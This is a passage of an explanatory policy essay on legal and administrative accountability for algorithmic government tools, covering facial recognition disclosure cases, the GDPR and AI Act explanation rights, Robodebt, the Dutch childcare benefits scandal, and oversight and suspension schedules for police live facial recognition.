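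The appeal judges disagreed and ordered the state to disclose everything. They reasoned that if the software suggests the wrong man, the witness will look at a line-up that does not contain the robber. The search may also have returned other people who could have committed the crime. Prosecutors said Arteaga should subpoena the information himself, but the judges put the burden on the state because the technology was new and no New Jersey court had found it reliable. They still allowed the witnesses' identifications as evidence.

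The appeal judges' reasoning is convincing, because a mistaken match can also mislead the witnesses, as it did in the wrongful arrests in Detroit.

Winning the appeal did little for Arteaga. The New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors then said they could not provide the details, largely because the New York police, who were outside the New Jersey court's reach, had made the match. Arteaga had already spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he would have had to stay there to use the right he had won to see the reasons. He pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children, and no jury heard a challenge to the match.

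The New Jersey Supreme Court has since narrowed the right. In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a murder case, the judges unanimously refused to treat the 13 items as a checklist for every defendant. Prosecutors must identify the software, its version, its published error rates, the database and the operator. They must also show how the police used the software, including the original picture, any edits and the other matches. If the state shows good cause to protect source code or another trade secret, the defendant must show a "particularized need" for it. Expert evidence can help show that need, and a judge can order the defence to keep the material confidential.

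This is probably a sensible compromise for facial recognition. One search ranked Miles eighth out of ten candidates, while another returned pictures of him in the top five places. His lawyer can ask who ranked above him in the first search, and why the two results differed so much, without reading any code. The lawyer told the judges he did not know how helpful the source code would be. It might not reveal much, because modern face-matching software depends mostly on millions of numbers learned from training photographs. A defence expert could learn more by running the same software on pictures of similar quality.

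The compromise would work less well for COMPAS. The weights in a risk score are the reasons for the result, so a defendant who cannot see them has little left to dispute.

The New Jersey judges left the trial judge to decide what happens if prosecutors fail to produce the basic information. In a case like Arteaga's, excluding the resulting identification from the trial would give police a strong reason to get that information before they send a picture to another state.

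### What a useful explanation contains

In the EU, people can have a right to an explanation outside a criminal trial. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which carried out the check, told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

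In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of a solely automated decision about them. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step qualifies. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

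A welfare agency could apply this by writing, "We suspended your payment because tax records show that you earned €900 in March, which you did not declare. We would not have suspended it if the undeclared amount had been less than €300." The claimant can see that the €900 was for work she did and declared in February. If the letter mentioned only "inconsistencies in your data", she would not know which documents to send.

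A clear explanation can still be false, and the claimant cannot check whether the limit really is €300 or whether the software also counted her postcode against her. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its formula and a list of scores calculated under the same rule, so that the woman could verify what it had told her. The EU judges required less. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see. The judges also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

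This procedure lets a company keep a secret from its competitors while authorities can still examine it. It would have avoided the impasse over SyRI, whose risk model even the judges could not examine. It depends on authorities being willing to examine a model and having staff who can understand it.

### How far the right reaches police decisions

The Austrian ruling covers a welfare agency that lets software decide, and after SCHUFA it probably also covers one whose officials rely heavily on a score. It does not directly cover police investigating crime, because they fall under the Law Enforcement Directive. That directive lets people ask the police what data they hold about them, but its right of access does not mention the logic of automated decisions. Governments can also restrict access to protect an investigation. The CJEU's ruling on airline passengers is closer to police work, and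 it requires that passengers be able to understand the criteria well enough to decide whether to sue.

Article 86 of the AI Act may fill some of the gap. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most types of high-risk system that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even when an officer makes the decision, so a man whom detectives arrested after a retrospective search could ask what part the match played and what other evidence they had.

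The right has several limits:

- The person has to ask, so she has to know about the system. The Act requires most agencies to tell people when they use a high-risk system to help decide about them, but for law enforcement it refers back to the directive's weaker rules on information.
- The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It may not have to explain how the software reached its output, which was what Loomis wanted to know.
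- EU or national law can create exceptions, and governments are likely to want them for policing.
- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that it matters only to people who cannot get an explanation under the GDPR. Many people who deal with the police are in that position.
- It does not entitle anyone to have the decision reversed.

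It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply to police systems. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the delay to December 2027 also covers the rules that classify police systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An agency could argue that nobody can use Article 86 against it before then.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

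Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme relied on simple arithmetic rather than AI. Entitlement to the main benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a figure for the whole year. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the average with the earnings the person had reported. If the two differed, the government asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply or could not document their earnings, the government could use the average to calculate a debt.

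In this simplified example, a benefit pays a woman A$550 a fortnight when she has no income, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She works for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit. She reports everything correctly.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
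| Benefit she was entitled to | None | A$550 |
| Earnings assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Entitlement calculated from the average | Not relevant, as she made no claim | A$100 |

She earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would lose A$450 of her benefit each fortnight, so the software calculates that the government overpaid her by A$450 thirteen times, or A$5,850. A 10% recovery fee, which the government added to many of these debts, brings the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

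Averaging can also hide a real debt. Someone who earns nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next, and never reports the income, is overpaid A$50 every second fortnight, or A$650 over the year. Because the average is A$100 a fortnight, the software detects no overpayment.

The woman could disprove the debt with payslips, but she might have to get them from an employer she had left years earlier. Government staff could have asked the employer, as they had often done before the scheme. Instead, the government treated a discrepancy as a debt unless she proved otherwise, although the law required it to establish that a debt existed.

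In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In July 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging or the need to change the law. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

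The commission's 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated decisions that would give people a clear way to seek a review and a plain-language explanation of how the process worked. Both would have helped the woman in the example. Anyone told "we divided your annual earnings by 26" could have seen the mistake.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority also made people prove that they had done nothing wrong. It paid parents an allowance towards childcare and demanded it back if it suspected fraud or found a problem with the paperwork. For years, it interpreted the law as all or nothing. A couple who received €12,000 but could not prove that they had paid the last €500 of their own share of the costs might have to repay the whole allowance, even if their children had attended the nursery every day.

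Tens of thousands of parents suffered in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and some lost their homes. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning risk model to help choose which benefit applications to check, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no information about why the model had selected them. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

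In Australia, the software calculated the false debt, while in the Netherlands it helped choose the families to whom officials then applied a harsh rule. An explanation of the risk model could have exposed the use of nationality, but it would not have saved the couple from repaying €12,000. They needed someone to overturn the all-or-nothing rule, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. The authority often stopped payments while it investigated, so families went without the money during the dispute. Some parents who asked for their files received largely blacked-out pages.

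### Why individual appeals miss shared errors

People cannot appeal against something they have not heard about. Deanna Amato, who brought a successful case against Robodebt in 2019, learned of her supposed debt when the government took her tax refund. The Dutch tax authority kept a separate list of more than 200,000 possible fraudsters, most of whom had no idea they were on it. Police risk scores may be even harder to discover, because someone officers stop more often will rarely learn that a score was the reason.

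Many people who do know will not appeal. Some assume that the government must be right, and others cannot spare the time or are afraid of making things worse. Of the 433,000 people who faced unlawful Robodebt claims, 88% had repaid at least some of the money, so the right to appeal gave them little protection in practice. The figure does not show how many accepted the debt, because the government took some of the money without their agreement, by reducing their benefits or keeping their tax refunds.

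Successful appeals can leave the same error uncorrected for people who did not appeal. Suppose software wrongly assigns debts to 10,000 people, 2% of them appeal, and 90% of those who appeal win. The tribunal cancels 180 debts and 9,820 remain. If 40 tribunal members hear the 200 appeals, each sees about five, which could easily look like isolated mistakes. The agency can still report that 98% of people did not contest their debts.

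An agency can also prevent a single case from becoming a precedent. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, and the scheme continued for more than two years. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero and argued that nothing was left to decide. Arteaga's guilty plea had a similar effect, because it ended his case before anyone could enforce the disclosure order.

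Individual cases can still succeed with enough support. Amato had lawyers from a public legal aid body, and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The government stopped relying on averages alone shortly before the court made its orders, but by then it had been sending out false debts for more than three years.

### The case for collective challenges

In a collective challenge, one case covers everyone affected by the same rule or tool. Few people would pay for an expert to dispute a debt of A$2,000, but a group can share the cost. It can also ask for records about all its members and find patterns that no member could see alone, such as the use of a nationality indicator. The agency cannot end the case by cancelling one person's debt, and a successful claim can bring refunds to people who never complained.

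In the Robodebt class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021, the government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of refunding the money it had taken. It agreed to pay another A$475 million in September 2025, after the Royal Commission had uncovered more evidence.

There are reasonable objections to group cases. In Robodebt, the first payment averaged less than A$300 a person before legal costs, and the government settled without admitting liability. Some members of a group may owe money, so a court cannot simply cancel every debt. A group case would also have done little to help Loomis argue about his own circumstances. These are reasons to keep individual appeals as well, and to let a court decide the common question first. In Robodebt, a court could have decided whether the government could lawfully use an average to establish a debt before considering whether a particular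 person owed money.

In the EU, nonprofit organisations can bring data protection claims, including claims against the police, on behalf of people who authorise them. The GDPR also lets member states allow such claims without anyone's authorisation, but the Law Enforcement Directive has no equivalent provision. This gap is serious because people who do not know the police have scored them cannot authorise anyone to act for them.

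Lawmakers could also extend the benefit of a successful appeal to other people affected by the same error. If a tribunal finds an error that probably affects other people, the agency should have to identify everyone in the same position, suspend collection from them, and correct their cases without waiting for them to appeal. In the example with 10,000 false debts, the first successful appeal could then protect the 9,800 people who never appealed.

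## Supervising the tool in use and stopping it

Appeals usually succeed long after the damage is done, and only for people who know about the tool. An agency therefore has to notice for itself when a tool that was accurate and proportionate at the start no longer is. The original approval covers one product with specific settings and a specific purpose, and all of these can change without anyone deciding to make the tool more intrusive.

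### How an approved tool changes

Watchlists tend to grow, and longer lists produce more false alerts, as in the London tests. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Corsight's Apollo 4, the software Essex Police use, produced one false alert per 57,000 faces with a list of 1,800 and one per 5,700 with a list of 18,000. If 20,000 people a day pass the cameras, the shorter list produces about one false alert every three days and the longer list three or four a day. An officer who adds a few hundred names a month may never think of it as an important decision.

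Software and thresholds also change, and testing a threshold on one product shows little about how it will work on another. Essex Police said they would set their threshold at 0.6 or above to keep error rates similar across groups. Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from tests of different software, used in London. An update from the same supplier can cause a similar problem, which is easier to miss because the product keeps its name.

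Temporary camera deployments can also become permanent. The High Court accepted the two deployments that Ed Bridges challenged partly because they were brief and covered a small area. A force that moves its cameras from a van to lampposts can no longer rely on that reasoning, however accurate the software is.

New purposes are probably the hardest change to control, because each one can look like a small extension of the last. The Home Office said police used facial recognition at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were apparently complying, and checking on them needs a different justification from arresting someone who is wanted. *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (The Dispute Index, October 2026) reported on government documents that describe live facial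 recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, which need not involve a crime. Kaelynn Narita of the campaign group the3million warned that mistakes in immigration records could lead to the wrong people being flagged. More accurate facial recognition would not prevent this, because it would still flag people whose records are wrong.

### What the agency has to log

Under Essex Police's live facial recognition policy of April 2026, officers record where, when and why each deployment took place, the make-up of the watchlist, the match threshold, the results and any problems. They also regularly check for missed matches by putting police volunteers on a separate "blue" watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. If the system normally recognises nine out of ten volunteers but one day recognises only five, the force knows that something is wrong with the light, the cameras or the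 software.

Essex Police do not routinely record the race or sex of the people on their watchlists. They argue that this would mean holding sensitive data without a policing need, and that the figures would not change the reasons for looking for anyone. But the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the composition of watchlists, and it is hard to see how a force could do that without the figures. A force could keep only the totals by race and sex when it compiles the list.

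Deletion causes a similar problem. Essex Police delete the watchlist and the personal data from alerts within 24 hours, and the video within 31 days unless they need it for a case or a complaint. This protects the people scanned, but a woman who complains after six weeks may find no footage of her stop, and an auditor cannot check whether an alert recorded as correct was correct. The force could keep an anonymous entry for every alert, and keep the two images the system compared for longer only when officers or the person stopped dispute the match.

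| Change to detect | What to log |
|---|---|
| A longer or different watchlist | Number of people by reason for inclusion; age and quality of the images; totals by ethnicity, sex and age |
| New software or settings | Version, threshold, date of the change, who approved it and which test they relied on |
| More surveillance | Hours, locations and faces scanned; whether the cameras are permanent |
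| A new purpose | The purpose of each deployment, with the results for each purpose |
| More errors | Every alert, what officers did about it and how it turned out; volunteers recognised and missed |
| Weaker human review | Time spent on each alert, the share rejected, and results with planted errors |

Many forces are not yet close to this standard. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the ICO audited five forces and found that they needed to improve their record keeping, accuracy checks and control over how long they keep images. Compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, which attract less public attention.

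### The AI Act's rights assessment and its closed register

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a public body to assess how most kinds of high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before it first uses them. The body must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and how the system could harm them. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the authority that supervises AI products.

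The most useful part for supervision is the duty to update the assessment when any of this changes. A force that assessed the occasional use of a van would have to revise its assessment before relying on it for permanent cameras. But the agency decides whether something has changed, it can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, and nobody has to approve the result. For most police systems the duty starts on 2 December 2027, although police who want to use live facial recognition under Article 5 must already complete the assessment.

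From the same date, Article 26 will require agencies to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. If an agency has reason to think a system poses a risk to people's rights, it will have to suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authority.

The Act also sets up an EU database of high-risk systems. Anyone will be able to look up a welfare agency's entry, which must include a summary of its rights assessment. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see, and a police force must give little more than its contact details and a link to the supplier's entry. Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help someone evade an investigation, but it is harder to justify for whether a force owns a face search tool, since the Metropolitan Police publish a log of every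 live facial recognition deployment and still make hundreds of arrests.

### Who can see the tool and who can stop it

The table shows the main forms of supervision in England and Wales.

| Supervisor | What it can see | Whether it can stop the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders and internal boards | Almost everything, as it happens | Yes, immediately |
| Ethics committee | What the force chooses to show it | No, it can only advise |
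| Data protection authority (ICO) | Records it asks for or inspects | Yes, if the force is breaking data protection law |
| Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | Deployments he observes and documents he receives | No, he encourages forces to follow a code |
| Parliament | Evidence from ministers, police and the public | Yes, by changing the law |
| Courts | Evidence about the claim in front of them | Yes, if someone sues and wins |

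The people who know most about a tool also have the strongest reasons to keep using it. In Essex, as in London, the Silver Commander can stop a deployment at any time, which is the quickest protection. But a commander sees only the alerts from that deployment, and the force will probably judge it by the arrests made. Essex Police must also notify the county's elected police, fire and crime commissioner before each deployment. That outside check will need replacing, because Sarah Jones (2026), a Home Office minister, has confirmed that the government will abolish police and crime commissioners in May 2028 and move their role largely to mayors.

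The ICO can legally order a force to stop using a tool, but much of its work depends on cooperation. It agreed the scope of its first audit of police facial recognition with the two Welsh forces, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. The five audits led to 107 recommendations, and Local Government Lawyer reports that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Cooperative audits are a good way to improve record keeping, but they are less likely to uncover a fault that nobody has mentioned. The ICO learned late about the bias in the Police National Database's search software.

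Parliament and the courts work slowly. The Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November 2026. Its questions include what governance would keep police use of technology proportionate, and it is accepting evidence until 3 February, according to the committee's *New inquiry* (2026). The government will not have to follow the committee's advice. A court ruling binds a police force, but the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges more than two years after the cameras scanned him.

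### Why Essex Police switched off their cameras

Essex Police began using live facial recognition regularly in August 2024. From January to June 2025, University of Cambridge researchers tested the system for the force, partly by having 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. It recognised about half of those on the watchlist. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that it was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. A Black person on the watchlist was therefore more likely to be caught than a white person on it.

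The force stopped its deployments when it received these results. The last one was on 26 August 2025, a year after regular use began. The National Physical Laboratory's report on the same software came three months after the Cambridge study and was much more favourable. It put the recognition rate at 89%, ranging from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, and found that the differences between groups could be due to chance.

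On 20 November, the force took the two conflicting studies to a local data ethics committee. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that members told the force not to ignore either study, to bring the research teams together, and to plan regular tests. The police's chief scientific adviser suggested a threshold between 50 and 55. The ICO, which audited the force that month, said the force should "reduce the risks" before using the cameras again, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

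Deployments resumed in April 2026 at a threshold of 55, the setting at which the Cambridge team had found the disparity. The supplier had updated the software in the meantime, and the force had revised its procedures. *Live Facial Recognition* (Essex Police, 2026), the force's account of the episode, cites the supplier's own confirmation as evidence that the update reduced the disparity, and mentions no independent test of the new version.

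The force also wrote that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge report. Four of the six people the system misidentified in that study were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were, and the researchers thought this unlikely to be due to chance alone. If errors were equally likely for everyone, Black participants would account for four or more of the six about one time in 27. Six errors are too few to establish how large the disparity is, but they are a reason to keep investigating it.

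To its credit, the force commissioned research that could embarrass it and acted on the result without waiting for an order. But the result came only after the force had started using the software. Big Brother Watch (2026) says that police had scanned 2.5 million faces by then, and that the group had warned them almost a year earlier about their failure to check the software's accuracy. The public learned of the pause only when the ICO published its audit in March 2026, nearly seven months after the last deployment.

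### Two tools that police abandoned

West Midlands Police have had an ethics committee since 2019, set up with the local police and crime commissioner. It advises on data projects and publishes its minutes, but the chief constable makes the decisions. The Home Office funded one of these projects, a model called Most Serious Violence that was meant to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. In early 2020 the developers found a coding error in their training data. Once they corrected it, the share of correct predictions fell from as much as 75% to less than 20%. That July the committee unanimously refused to support further development of the model in its existing form, and the police dropped it without using it in an operation.

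The Metropolitan Police took far longer to give up the Gangs Matrix, a database it created in 2012 that gave each suspected gang member an automated score for the risk of violence. In November 2018 the ICO ordered changes after finding that the database broke data protection law, partly because the force did not distinguish clearly between victims and offenders. The force removed many names but kept using the database. In November 2022 it settled a legal challenge by accepting that the database had operated unlawfully, and it closed the database in February 2024, more than five years after the ICO's order.

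The West Midlands model was dropped even though the committee had no power to stop it, while the Gangs Matrix stayed in use despite the ICO's ample powers. Timing probably explains much of the difference. A model that no officer uses yet is easy to drop, especially if it has just failed a test. By 2018 the Gangs Matrix was part of daily police work, and the ICO had ordered the force to correct it rather than close it.

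### The British government's plan for a watchdog

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a new legal framework for England and Wales. It has several parts:

- **A statute.** Police could use facial recognition only if the use is proportionate and based on intelligence, which the announcement explains as officers believing that wanted people "could be present in an area".
- **A code of practice.** The government would write it in consultation with the new watchdog, and every force would have to follow it. Businesses would get a separate code.
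- **Bias testing.** Independent testers would check the technology for bias by age, sex and race.
- **A single oversight body.** It would take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

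The consultation behind this drew 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government also wants systems kept under review, which would address the problem of tools that change after approval.

A single watchdog should help, because forces now answer to several regulators with overlapping roles. But its power to stop a force looks weaker than the ICO's. It would have to persuade a judge first, whereas the ICO can already issue an enforcement notice itself and leave the force to appeal. The phrase "could be present" also matters a lot, because a wanted Londoner could be almost anywhere in London. A statute worded that loosely would permit most of what the Metropolitan Police already do.

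William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but thinks it lacks detail. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) asks, among other things:

- how the law will measure necessity and proportionality;
- which safeguards will be in the statute, and which only in the code;
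- who will decide whether a particular use of the technology works and is acceptable;
- what meaningful oversight will involve in practice;
- whether the new body will have enough money.

The first two matter most for anyone who wants to challenge a deployment. A statute that only requires use to be "proportionate" adds little, since human rights law already requires that. It would add more if it limited the size of watchlists, set a minimum seriousness of offence, or required outside approval for permanent cameras. If such limits appear only in the code, a later government could probably loosen them with less scrutiny from Parliament.

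All of this depends on the Police Reform Bill. Webster was still waiting for it on 17 November, and there seems to be no report that the government has introduced it since. Meanwhile, the Home Office is spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

### Making unauthorised use an offence

Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), a group of academics, propose that Parliament make it a criminal offence to use biometric and similar surveillance for law enforcement unless the user meets the conditions in the statute. Their proposal, made in the consultation response *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, is modelled on the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which works this way for activities such as intercepting communications.

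Their framework would regulate activities instead of listing technologies, so it would cover new methods, such as tracking people by their clothes, from the start. It would sort uses into low, medium and high risk. For a high-risk use, the police would need prior permission from an independent regulator and could use only certified technology. The same rules would apply to shops and other private bodies that do similar work.

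This would give an officer a personal reason to check that a deployment is authorised, and enforcement would not depend on a member of the public finding out and suing. The main difficulty is that criminal law needs clear boundaries, while Oswald and colleagues also want the statute to rely on broad principles such as reasonableness. An officer should not risk prosecution because a court later disagrees about whether a deployment was proportionate. Parliament could avoid this by limiting the offence to clear breaches, such as scanning without any authorisation or using a watchlist for a purpose that nobody approved. The regulator and the civil courts would still handle disputes about proportionality.

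### A review schedule with grounds for suspension

A force can set its own limits without waiting for a statute, but the national standard for false alerts is too weak to be a useful one. The College of Policing's guidance treats about one false alert per 1,000 faces as acceptable. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports, using the supplier's figures, that Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces and got 173 alerts in their first 22 deployments after the pause. The guidance would have allowed about 353 false alerts, so the system would have met the standard even if all 173 alerts had been false.

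The supplier reports no false matches, but officers intervened after 143 of the 173 alerts, so some of the other 30 may have been wrong without anyone finding out. There should therefore be one limit on the share of alerts that are wrong and another on the share that nobody resolved.

The numbers in this schedule are illustrative. A force would have to set its own from local tests and publish them before it sees the results.

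| When | What the force checks | Example ground for suspension |
|---|---|---|
| After every deployment | Serious errors; recognition of 20 police volunteers | Officers arrest someone because of a false alert, or the system recognises fewer than 14 volunteers |
| Every month, using the last three months | Wrong and unresolved alerts | More than 5% of alerts are false, or more than 20% are unresolved |
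| Every three months | Human review; people found | Officers reject fewer than 70% of planted false matches, or the police scan more than 10,000 people for each person found |
| Every year | Differences between groups | One group has so many of the false alerts that chance would produce the result less than one time in 20 |
| Before any change of purpose, software or threshold, a longer watchlist than approved, or permanent cameras | Whether the original assessment still applies | The change goes ahead without a new assessment and approval |

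The volunteer test shows how to choose such a number. If the system normally recognises 89% of people, it will recognise fewer than 14 out of 20 by chance only about one time in 240, so false alarms will be rare. If its recognition rate has dropped to 50%, the test will detect the drop about 94% of the time. A test with only five volunteers would be much less reliable at telling the two situations apart.

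Small numbers are a bigger problem for the annual check. A force with two false alerts a year cannot tell from them whether the tool is biased, so it should pool its records with other forces that use the same software and settings. It also needs an estimate of who walks past its cameras. The four errors out of six in the Cambridge study would have triggered a suspension under this rule. Suspending the tool on such thin evidence is reasonable because it only pauses use while someone investigates.

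Someone outside the facial recognition team should apply the limits, and the force should announce any suspension within a week. Before restarting, it should publish the cause of the suspension and the results of an independent test of the exact version it intends to use. Approval should expire after 12 months, so the force has to justify the cameras again using a year of its own records.
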